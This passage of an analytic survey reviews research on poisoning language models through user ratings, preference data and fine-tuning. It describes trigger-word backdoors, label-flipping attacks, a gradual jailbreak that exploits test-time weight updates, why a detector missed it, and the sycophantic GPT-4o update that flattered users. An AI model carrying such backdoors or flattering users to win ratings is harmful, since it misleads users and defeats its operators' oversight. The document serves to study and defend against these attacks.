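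Agreement isn't guaranteed, because the model could learn something much narrower, such as a habit of favouring one side when a user asks for a random choice, which wouldn't harm other users. How much carries over has to be tested experimentally.

### What the experiments changed

Hillel and colleagues worked mainly with Zephyr-7B and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained the models with KTO, typically on 2,000 rated responses, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

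The attacker tried to teach the model invented facts about two fictional animals and false financial news in four headlines, one of which announced an emergency rise in US interest rates. The attacker also tried to train the model to write insecure code that contacts a website without checking that the site is genuine.

Hillel and colleagues used a script to assemble the poisoned examples instead of collecting them from live conversations. The script arranged prompts, responses and ratings as they would appear in an attacker's log, and the researchers separately confirmed that models do produce the false answers. This is a reasonable simulation, but it gives the attacker cleaner examples than real use would. In measuring how often the models gave the false answer, the researchers included responses that also contained correct information or remarks about the coin toss.

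They then tested the trained model in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model chose between a false statement and a correct one (the code questions had three options). In the open-ended test, it answered a plain question in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer showed signs of the poison.

| What the attacker taught | False option chosen in multiple choice | Poisoned answers to open-ended questions |
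|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% before the attack; 51% after it, or 65% with the real question added to the prompt | No lasting hold at the usual volumes; 11% at large volume |
| False financial news | 34% before; 80.7% after | No lasting hold at the usual volumes; 8% at large volume |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% |

The multiple-choice results are large, but with two options, a model that guesses picks the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% for invented animals therefore means that the attack removed the model's usual tendency to reject the false statement but did not make the model favour it. At 65%, the model did favour the false statement, though not strongly. The news result ended higher than the animal result but also started higher, and its rise of 47 percentage points was smaller than the 60-point rise for animals. The exact news figure is uncertain because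 Hillel and colleagues give it as 86.7% on a poster for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The false options also came from the statements the researchers had used in training, so the model may have preferred them partly because the sentences were familiar.

Zephyr's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across academic subjects, it scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the researchers inserted the false facts directly. The score was similarly stable after the attacks through ratings. An operator who relied on that kind of benchmark would have released the model without noticing the poisoning.

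Dilution didn't protect the model either. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, a poisoning ratio of about 1%, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time in multiple choice, which is within the range for runs with ten times that ratio. One determined user could supply 100 ratings in a day or two. The researchers also suggest that clean preference data helps the poisoned behaviour to generalise. This is possible, but a run with 10,100 examples also takes about five times as many training steps as one with 2,000, so the runs differ in more than the amount of clean data. Results from one small model can't establish whether the number of poisoned examples generally matters more than their share.

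### Why false facts rarely appeared in open-ended answers

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the right-hand column of the table is the better guide to what other users would see. There, invented facts and false news did not take hold at the volumes that had worked in multiple choice. Hillel and colleagues raised the number of poisoned examples to 5,000 out of 10,000, a share no ordinary user would control, and still got only 16%. The figures of 11% and 8% come from their poster, which gives no precise volume.

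As an upper bound, the researchers tested a hypothetical insider who could write training examples directly, pairing the plain question with the false answer and an upvote. With the usual 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the model chose the false option in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave the false answer in 93% of open-ended ones.

Preference training can therefore change what a model of this size states as fact, which some researchers had doubted. The insider and the ordinary user reward much the same false sentences, but their prompts differ. The user can obtain such a sentence only with a prompt that includes the random choice, and most of what the model learns from it stays tied to prompts of that kind. An ordinary user's lack of control over the response does protect facts, and multiple-choice tests understate that protection.

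Differences in training may explain part of the gap. For the open-ended tests, Hillel and colleagues trained the models at one-fifth the learning rate, with three passes through the data instead of one, because KTO otherwise made the models collapse. But false facts can appear in open-ended answers, as the insider's 93% result shows, so these differences are unlikely to be the main reason.

The results also weakened when the researchers replaced KTO with DPO and kept the model, data and poisoning ratios the same. The effects were about 11% and 5%, which Hillel and colleagues call "comparable" to those under KTO. They are similar to the weak open-ended results, but far below the 51% to 81% that KTO produced in multiple choice. The claim that the attack works regardless of the training method needs stronger evidence.

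An experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar weakness in DPO even with a more powerful attacker, who wrote both responses in 10% of the preference pairs. The preferred response expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. After training, Qwen2.5-7B expressed the negative view in 7% of its answers to new prompts about AI, up from 1%. Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, went from 1% to 30%.

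Both models learned the preference for the attacker's responses almost perfectly, but this did not make them write those responses. Qwen assigned the higher probability to the attacker's response in 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 1.3%, and Pythia did so in 98.7%, up from 6.5%.

Poisoning can make a model choose a false sentence on a multiple-choice test even if the model would rarely write that sentence unprompted. Suppose a model would write a certain correct sentence once in 10,000 attempts and a certain false one once in a million. If poisoning makes the false sentence a thousand times more likely, it becomes ten times as likely as the correct one, and the model will pick it in a two-way choice. The model will still write it only once in a thousand attempts, because its other possible outputs are unchanged. Real claims can be worded in many ways, which helps the attacker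 somewhat, but a multiple-choice test still greatly exaggerates how often the model will make a false claim unprompted.

Insecure code is the exception, probably for a related reason. The flaw is a single setting in an otherwise normal program, and programmers often use it, so the model has presumably seen it many times. The attacker only has to influence one small choice that the model already makes when someone asks for such a program, whereas an invented animal requires the model to replace its whole answer. A small change can also make the answer to a real request dangerous, while a user who reads about an unknown jungle animal may at least wonder where it came from. On this evidence, ratings are a more practical way to spread a bad habit that is already common than a new falsehood.

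The evidence covers only two animals, four headlines and one coding flaw. Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial pipeline, and they acknowledge that providers may already have filters that would stop the attack. They contacted major providers about the attack.

Their setup trained the model directly on every rating and gave the attacker's ratings the same weight as anyone else's. Some operators handle ratings differently. Meta discards near-identical prompts and uses thumbs-up clicks only to train a small classifier, so hundreds of similar random-choice prompts would have trouble getting through and would affect the model less directly if they did. An operator that trains directly on lightly filtered ratings is at greater risk, particularly if its product writes code.

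### When the model learns from the queries themselves

Some experimental systems use test-time learning, in which a model adjusts its weights to the text it receives while in use, without needing a rating. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a chat service of this kind, in which a user could influence the weights just by typing.

The service gives each session its own adapter, which starts with no effect. After answering a query, the service trains the adapter for one step to predict the words of that query better, but doesn't train it on the model's reply. Queries that the model predicts poorly get more weight. The weight is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the average of $-\log(\text{probability})$ per word fragment, so a query whose $s$ is one unit higher gets about 2.7 times the weight. The service discards the adapter when the session ends.

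The attacker wants an answer to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. They start with a harmless query on the same topic, escalate over eleven turns, and make the request in the twelfth. This gradual jailbreak also works on ordinary chatbots, so a high success rate alone would not show that the model had learned from the ratings. Feng and colleagues therefore ran every sequence twice, once with the updates and once with the adapter frozen. The user's queries were the same in both runs, but the model's replies could differ.

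The experiment used 100 harmful requests, with one sequence for each, on four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model scored the final answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. The table gives the success rate for the model's most likely answer and the share of requests for which at least one of ten random answers succeeded.

| Model | Single answer, frozen | Single answer, updating | Any of ten, frozen | Any of ten, updating |
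|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Updating the models raised the attack success rate by an average of 13 percentage points for single answers and 22.25 points when one success in ten answers was enough. On the two Qwen models, most of the successful attacks would have succeeded without any updates. Updating made more difference for Llama and Gemma, which resisted the same conversations fairly well while frozen. It more than doubled their success rates when one success in ten was enough.

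The increase depended on the text used to train the adapter. In a further test, the model still received and answered the attacker's queries, but the service instead trained the adapter on harmless queries on the same topic, harmful queries on a different topic, or unrelated harmless instructions. Each replacement removed most of the increase. This is strong evidence that the attacker's words influenced the model through the weights as well as through the conversation, and that merely disturbing the weights was not enough.

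Feng and colleagues explain the effect with the same kind of inner product as above. Learning to predict a query similar to the final request moves the weights in a direction that also makes an answer to that request more likely. The updates did not consistently help two other gradual jailbreaks, which avoid openly harmful wording until late in the conversation or altogether.

The attack depends on openly harmful text, so it is fairly easy to spot in the queries. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard flagged all 100 attack sequences before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh turns. The test covered only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the classifier would interrupt an innocent session.

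The attack was much harder to spot in the weights. Feng and colleagues tried an existing detector that checks whether an update has made a fixed set of harmful answers more likely overall. On Qwen3-8B, it caught none of the 73 successful attacks in that test. When they applied it to each update instead, it flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of innocent ones. It failed because the adapter had mainly become more willing to answer one request, which barely changed the average across many requests.

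This attack changes only the attacker's own session, so it is closer to a jailbreak with help from the weights than to feedback poisoning. It is also easier than poisoning through ratings, because the model only has to carry what it learned into the next turn of the same conversation, while a rating has to influence the answer to a stranger's question in a different one.

An attack would reach further if an operator kept the adapter and shared it between users, as the CLaaS prototype's design would allow. Feng and colleagues took the adapters from the attack sessions on Qwen3-8B and asked the final requests again without the preceding conversations. For the request from an adapter's own session, the success rate rose from 1% to 8% for a single answer, and from 5% to 35% for at least one of ten answers. For the other 99 requests, the single-answer rate rose only from 1% to 2.1%. This suggests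 that a later user of such an adapter would be noticeably more likely to get the harmful answer the attacker had worked towards, but hardly more likely to get the others.

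## How much poisoned feedback an attack needs

Researchers measure the size of a poisoning attack either as a share of the training data (the poisoning ratio) or as a number of examples. The difference matters for a deployed system. Suppose an operator trains on ten million ratings. If an attack needs 1% of them, the attacker has to supply 100,000, which would take a large network of accounts. If it needs 250 regardless of the total, one person could supply them in a few evenings.

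Neither measure predicts success in general. Honest feedback counteracts poisoned feedback mostly when it covers similar inputs, so the size of the whole dataset can matter very little. Success also depends on whether the attacker can write whole training examples or only flip labels, and on whether the poison reaches one stage of training or several.

### Votes on one comparison

A short calculation shows how the total amount of data can drop out. It is a simplification in which only the votes on one comparison set its score. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one. An attacker casts 100 votes for the bad answer, and honest users cast 20 for the good one. If $\Delta$ is the bad answer's score minus the good answer's, the Bradley–Terry loss for these 120 votes is

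$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -100\log\sigma(\Delta) - 20\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $100\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = 20\,\sigma(\Delta)$. The fitted probability that a person prefers the bad answer is therefore 100/120, or 83%, and the reward gap is $\Delta = \ln 5 = 1.61$. Votes on other topics add terms to the loss, but $\Delta$ doesn't appear in them, so the gap is the same whether the dataset holds 120 votes or ten million. With ten million votes, the poisoning ratio is only 0.001%.

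Training the policy then amplifies the gap. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the bad answer against the good one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, which is $5^2 = 25$ when $\beta = 0.5$. If the reference policy gave the bad answer 1% of the time, the odds go from 1:99 to 25:99, and the new policy gives it about 20% of the time.

More generally, $a$ attacking votes against $h$ honest ones multiply the odds of the bad answer by $(a/h)^{1/\beta}$. With 20 votes on each side, the multiplier is 1 and the policy doesn't change. With 500 honest votes against the attacker's 100, the odds fall by a factor of 25. The number of votes an attacker needs therefore grows with the number of honest ratings, so a subject that few people rate takes few votes to attack.

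A real reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so a vote on one prompt also affects scores on similar prompts. The attacker's votes spread this way, and so do honest votes, which count against the attacker even if nobody else has rated the exact prompt. Chatbots seldom write the same two answers twice, so few votes fall on any single pair, and the amount of poisoned feedback an attack needs depends heavily on which prompts the reward model treats as similar.

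Real training also stops early. In one pass through the data, each of a hundred votes changes the weights only slightly and only once, so the gap may stay well below 1.61. Some training methods shrink it further by assuming that a share of the labels is false. A backdoor makes the attack easier, because honest users never type the trigger and so cast no votes on prompts that contain it.

### Early attacks on preference data

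In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who wants to plant a secret trigger word that makes a model comply with any harmful request. The annotator writes a harmful prompt ending in the trigger, receives two responses from the model, and labels the more harmful one as better. To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, added the trigger to a random subset, and swapped that subset's labels.

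A small amount of poisoned feedback was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Without poison, the model scored the safer response higher in 73% of test comparisons that contained the trigger. With 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, that fell to 43%, and with twenty times as many it fell to 27%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem.

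The chat model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The threshold was the same for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy generates, which probably explains much of the gap between 212 and 2,100. A corrupted reward model would give a harmful response a high score, but it has none to score if the policy always refuses. More poisoned prompts give the policy more chances to produce one, provided that PPO reuses the annotators' prompts, as Rando and Tramèr assume. If the operator used fresh prompts, the policy would never be shown the trigger at this stage.

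One of Rando and Tramèr's experiments bears on whether the ratio or the number of poisoned prompts matters. At a ratio of 3%, the attack failed after one pass of PPO through the data but succeeded after two. The second pass doubled the policy's exposure to both poisoned and clean prompts, so the ratio stayed the same. But the backdoor was weaker than after a single pass at 5%, even though the policy had met poisoned prompts more often (about 2,550 times against 2,130). Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the ratio matters more. It seems more like evidence that neither figure is enough by itself to predict the outcome. The second pass also repeated old prompts, which isn't the same as adding new ones.

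The attack required less poisoned feedback when its target was narrower. When the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, a 3% poisoning rate was enough in one pass, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other harmful topics.

Later attacks include RankPoison (Wang and colleagues, 2023), which flips preference labels without changing the text, and Best-of-Venom (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024), which adds new preference pairs. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the poisoned share of the data at 1–5% for this group of attacks, which includes Rando and Tramèr's. It also found DPO somewhat easier to poison than PPO, as did an earlier comparison by Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024).

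Dutta and colleagues replaced the fixed trigger word with an angry tone. Their attacker adds varied angry remarks to violent requests and swaps the labels, hoping that the model will help any angry person with violent plans. The table shows how often two models gave harmful answers to violent requests with angry remarks that were not in the training data.

| Model and training method | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
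|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 72% | 86% |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 62% | 76% |
| Gemma-2B, PPO | 57% | 69% |

Raising the share of poisoned feedback from 1% to 10% increased the rate of harmful responses to targeted inputs by only 12 to 14 percentage points, so most of the effect was already present at 1%. The poison can't account for all of these harmful responses, because the same models also responded harmfully to more than 20% of inputs outside the target group.

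The PPO result at 1% seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold. The narrower target may explain part of the difference. Dutta and colleagues also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, and later experiments suggest that this matters a lot.

### Constant numbers in pre-training and fine-tuning

Raising the poisoning ratio in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number of poisoned examples, so a result such as "5%" can't show whether the ratio or the number made the attack work. To separate the two, researchers must hold the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary the amount of clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They point out that earlier studies of attacks on later stages of training often reported only a ratio and didn't examine how success changes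 with the mix of clean and poisoned data. Their examples include Rando and Tramèr's attack and PoisonBench (Fu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose results showed that poisoning is feasible in preference training, including DPO.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The attacker's documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

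The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A version of the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, run through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave the same result.

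The design of the fine-tuning experiment helps explain this. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one clean example in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The rest of the clean data, whose amount they varied widely, consisted of harmless instructions, and nothing in it contradicted the lesson that the trigger means "comply". This extra data was like votes on other topics in the 100-against-20 calculation, which don't affect the result.

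In these experiments, the attacker writes whole documents or examples for pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. The experiments don't cover reward models, RLHF, DPO or KTO, so 250 isn't an estimate of how many thumbs-up clicks an attack needs. The number may also differ for behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether theirs would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The closest evidence for ratings is Hillel and colleagues' run with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, where the attack still worked on multiple-choice questions.

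The fine-tuning result applies more directly to products that learn from edits, such as Tencent's code-completion model, because users supply the training text.

Even there, the attacker's share of the data matters, because the operator trains on only a selection of it. If an attack needed 250 poisoned examples, they would make up 0.5% of the 50,000 in Tencent's main training set. If Tencent selected at random and its filters caught nothing, the attacker would have to produce about 0.5% of the requests, which could take as many as 50 of the product's 10,000 or so daily users. When an operator draws a training set of fixed size from a growing log, attacks therefore get harder as the product becomes more popular, even if the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, because Tencent's selection isn't random and its model differs from those in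 the experiments.

### Poisoning two stages at once

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training often use data from different sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker poisons the data for both. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger phrase to some of these requests and wrote harmful answers to replace the refusals. In the preference stage, the attacker added the same trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected responses, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack. Sanderson and colleagues then counted how often the model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

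| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Preference training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | – | None yet | Over 90% |
| Up to 4% | None | DPO | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | DPO | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | DPO | 60.8% |
| 2% | None | PPO | Near zero |
| None | 5% | PPO | Near zero |
| 2% | 5% | PPO | High in the three larger models; no effect in Qwen3 1.7B |

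The DPO figures in the table are for Qwen3 1.7B. Fine-tuning alone planted a strong backdoor with only 90 poisoned examples, but clean preference training with either DPO or PPO brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in all four models.

Under DPO, poisoned preference pairs worked on their own, and poisoned fine-tuning data made them somewhat more effective. Sanderson and colleagues describe the contributions as additive and compare strategies with the same "total budget" of 1.5%, but the percentages they add are of different datasets. The split attack poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples, or about 22, and 1% of the preference pairs, or about 425 if they used the whole dataset, which Rando and Tramèr also used. On that assumption, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples, against about 640 for the attack on preference data alone, so the advantage of splitting is larger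 than the percentages suggest. Splitting improved the success rate modestly, from 92.8% to 100%, and the poisoned preference pairs clearly accounted for most of the attack's success.

With PPO, neither poisoned dataset had much effect without the other. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data failed when the fine-tuning data was clean, and the backdoor from fine-tuning disappeared when the reward model was clean. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. With 5% of the reward data poisoned, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples was enough to make Llama's answers to triggered requests clearly more harmful.

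This could be because PPO can reward a harmful response only after the policy writes one. Suppose a cleanly fine-tuned model complies with a triggered request once in 10,000 attempts, and PPO includes 2,000 triggered prompts. The model will comply 0.2 times on average, so the poisoned reward model has almost nothing to reinforce. If a fine-tuning backdoor makes the model comply 90% of the time, it will comply about 1,800 times. A clean reward model then penalises those responses and trains the backdoor away, while a poisoned one rewards them and keeps it.

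Testing each stage alone can therefore mislead an operator. Suppose one team checks the fine-tuning data by training a model on it, then running clean PPO and measuring the result. It finds almost no harmful behaviour and approves the data. Another team checks the preference data, starting from a cleanly fine-tuned model, and approves that too. Both teams measured correctly, but the company then trains on both datasets and releases a model with a working backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion.

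Testing too early can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In a test that stops after fine-tuning, the backdoor would work over 90% of the time, even though preference training on clean data would then remove it. Similarly, Rando and Tramèr's reward model looked badly compromised with 212 poisoned comparisons, but compromising the final chat model took ten times as many.

Their 5% threshold also needs a qualification, because the fine-tuning data in Rando and Tramèr's main experiments was poisoned too, a choice they made for simplicity. They state that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but Sanderson and colleagues found that it failed with clean data at the same ratio. The two studies used different models and training settings, so both may be right. Still, it would be unwise to treat 5% as the established threshold for an attack through preference labels alone.

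Sanderson and colleagues also claim that preference training deactivates the fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it. Their three-stage experiment is evidence against this, because the backdoor largely failed to return when they ran clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and PPO with a poisoned reward model. The successful two-stage attack had no clean stage in between, so the poisoned reward may have preserved a backdoor that was still active rather than reactivated a dormant one. A backdoor that the attacker planted or reinforced during DPO did persist into PPO.

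Two attackers with different triggers helped each other much less. In the DPO experiment with Llama, a clean reward model gave an average score of 1.14 to answers without a trigger, 0.44 to answers after the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 to answers after the DPO trigger. With both triggers in the prompt, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone. Under PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had almost none. The strong combined attack therefore seems to require access to both datasets, either by one attacker or by two who agree on a trigger. One person could have that access if an operator uses the same log of user feedback for fine-tuning and preference training.

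It is unclear which model the exact success rates for combinations of poisoned fine-tuning and PPO describe. The caption of the chart showing them names Qwen3 1.7B, but according to the text, that was the one model that resisted this attack. Separate results for Llama support the main conclusion, because its triggered and untriggered answers differed only when the attacker had poisoned both fine-tuning and PPO.

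### What the theory proves

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived mathematical bounds on the number of poisoned comparisons. Their attacker knows everything about the training process, invents whole comparisons and adds them to a dataset of $\bar n$ clean ones. The aim is to make the entire trained policy match a target, which is more ambitious than changing answers on one subject. The reward model is linear: it multiplies a fixed list of features of each response by a list of weights. If $\omega^\dagger$ is a list of weights that leads to the target policy, one of their bounds for RLHF, applied to single-turn conversations, becomes

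$$\hat n \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.28} \right\rceil$$

Here $\hat n$ is the number of poisoned comparisons and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. If $\omega^\dagger$ has length 1 and the penalty is negligible, the right-hand side is about $7\bar n$, or seven poisoned comparisons for every clean one.

This is an upper bound, so seven for every one would be enough, but far fewer might do. It grows with the dataset because it assumes the worst case, in which every clean comparison counts against the target as strongly as possible. Comparisons on unrelated subjects would usually have much less effect, as in the calculation with 100 votes against 20. Nika and colleagues note that the attacker may need no examples if the clean data already favours the target.

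DPO also has a proven lower bound, $\hat n \ge C - \bar n$, where $\hat n$ is the number of poisoned comparisons and $\bar n$ is the number of clean ones. The constant $C$ grows with $\lambda$ and with the distance between the target policy and the reference policy. If $C$ is 1,000, an attacker needs at least 1,000 poisoned comparisons when there is no clean data. With 400 clean comparisons the bound falls to 600, and with 5,000 it is negative and sets no minimum. The theory is therefore compatible with the idea that large datasets require large amounts of poison, but doesn't prove it.

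Nika and colleagues conclude from theory that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. In the experiments with PPO, however, DPO was easier to poison. A likely reason is that the theory assumes training finds the best policy exactly, but in practice PPO may never find a response that a corrupted reward model would score highly.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset. They say Nika and colleagues showed that an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset, but Nika and colleagues' bounds don't establish that. Yang, Xu and Lai's own result for flipped labels does include a useful lower bound.

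They study DPO for a simple kind of policy that, like the linear reward model, works from fixed features. Let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let $o_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which response the rater preferred. If $m_i$ is the policy's current margin between the responses, the gradient of the loss is $-o_i\beta\,\sigma(-o_i\beta m_i)\,\Delta\psi_i$ before the flip and $+o_i\beta\,\sigma(o_i\beta m_i)\,\Delta\psi_i$ after it. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by

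$$v_i = o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$$

This change doesn't depend on the policy's weights. Each label therefore gives the attacker one fixed push, to use or leave alone.

Training settles on the target policy only if the gradient there is zero. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target, the attacker needs a set of flips that together change the gradient by $-g^\dagger$. Yang, Xu and Lai limit each response's features to length 1, so each flip changes the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 4, for example, that is at least 20 flips. Because $g^\dagger$ is the sum of the gradients from the clean comparisons, its length tends to grow with the amount of honest feedback that contradicts the target. Feedback that the target policy already fits contributes little.

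An attacker who writes whole comparisons can push the reward model in whatever direction is most useful. One who can only flip labels is limited to the directions already in the dataset, and there may be no set of flips that reaches the target. Deciding whether such a set exists is computationally hard in general.

Yang and colleagues tested two methods for finding which labels to flip in a public dataset of human preferences. The methods searched for 7 flips among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401, and could recover the correct ones under favourable conditions. The researchers had chosen those flips in advance and defined the target as the resulting policy, so a small successful attack was certain to exist. The experiments show that a well-informed attacker can find the right labels, but they don't show how few flips would achieve a goal that the attacker chose for other reasons.

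The search also requires the features and labels of every comparison. An insider with access to the stored ratings might have these, but an ordinary user wouldn't. It isn't clear how much that knowledge would help against a real language model. When Rando and Tramèr's attacker picked the comparisons with the greatest difference in harmfulness, the effect on the reward model was close to that of picking at random.

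## How feedback goes wrong without an attacker

Feedback can make a model worse even when nobody is trying to corrupt it. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and may reward an answer simply for agreeing with them. The software may lose or misread their reactions. A rating may also stay in the training data after the model or the user has changed. These faults need different repairs. Fixing a logging bug, for example, won't make people prefer honest answers.

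### Who leaves ratings

Users rarely rate replies. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 regular users of a coding assistant for Google's own programmers over nine weeks in spring 2025. The users wrote about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the assistant's replies, or 0.6%, in about 2% of conversations.

When ratings are this rare, a small group can supply most of them. Suppose a tenth of users rate 5% of the answers they get, while everyone else rates 0.5%. If both groups use the assistant equally often, that tenth supplies 53% of the ratings, and a reward model trained on them mostly learns what that tenth likes. Nam and colleagues don't report who their raters were, so we can't tell from their data how large this bias was at Google.

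Dissatisfied users can also disappear from the data by leaving. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of users' messages and found that users with a more negative tone in one four-week period were slightly less likely to return in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, and many things affect whether a programmer keeps using a tool. Still, an operator that learns from its current users may gradually lose the feedback of the people its product served worst.

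Users who reveal an opinion in their messages mostly complain. In Google's data, about 7% of messages had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. *WildFeedback* (2024) examined 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. Most users gave no sign either way, which could mean they were content or had given up.

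A complaint may also stem from an unclear prompt or a justified refusal rather than the quality of the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined both as possible causes. Thumbs ratings and short comments do little to help the operator tell such cases apart because, as *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes, they mostly just accept or reject an answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

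The best-documented case of users rewarding the wrong quality is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and later withdrew. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts on the episode.

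The second post, from May 2, explains the training. The update added users' ratings as a reward signal, made better use of the model's memory of each user and included fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

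A new reward signal can change a model's behaviour considerably without outweighing the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while a signal based on ratings scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the ratings get weight $w$ and the primary signal gets $1-w$, the flattering answer's advantage in total reward is

$$\Delta = 0.3w - 0.4(1-w) = 0.7w - 0.4$$

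The difference $\Delta$ is −0.40 when $w = 0$ and −0.19 when $w = 0.3$, so the honest answer scores higher in both cases. But the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the flattering answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.3 increases the share of flattering answers from about 2% to 13%. These numbers are only an illustration.

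OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

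The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. The testers' unease was more useful evidence because it didn't depend on what users had clicked.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

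OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block future releases, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In the first post, it promised to change the feedback itself by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI published both posts within about a week of the update, so they can't show whether it kept these promises.

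Most of these promises concern evaluation and release. That makes sense if the ratings were sincere, because a filter for fake accounts would not have removed ratings from real users who enjoyed being flattered.

### When the record is wrong

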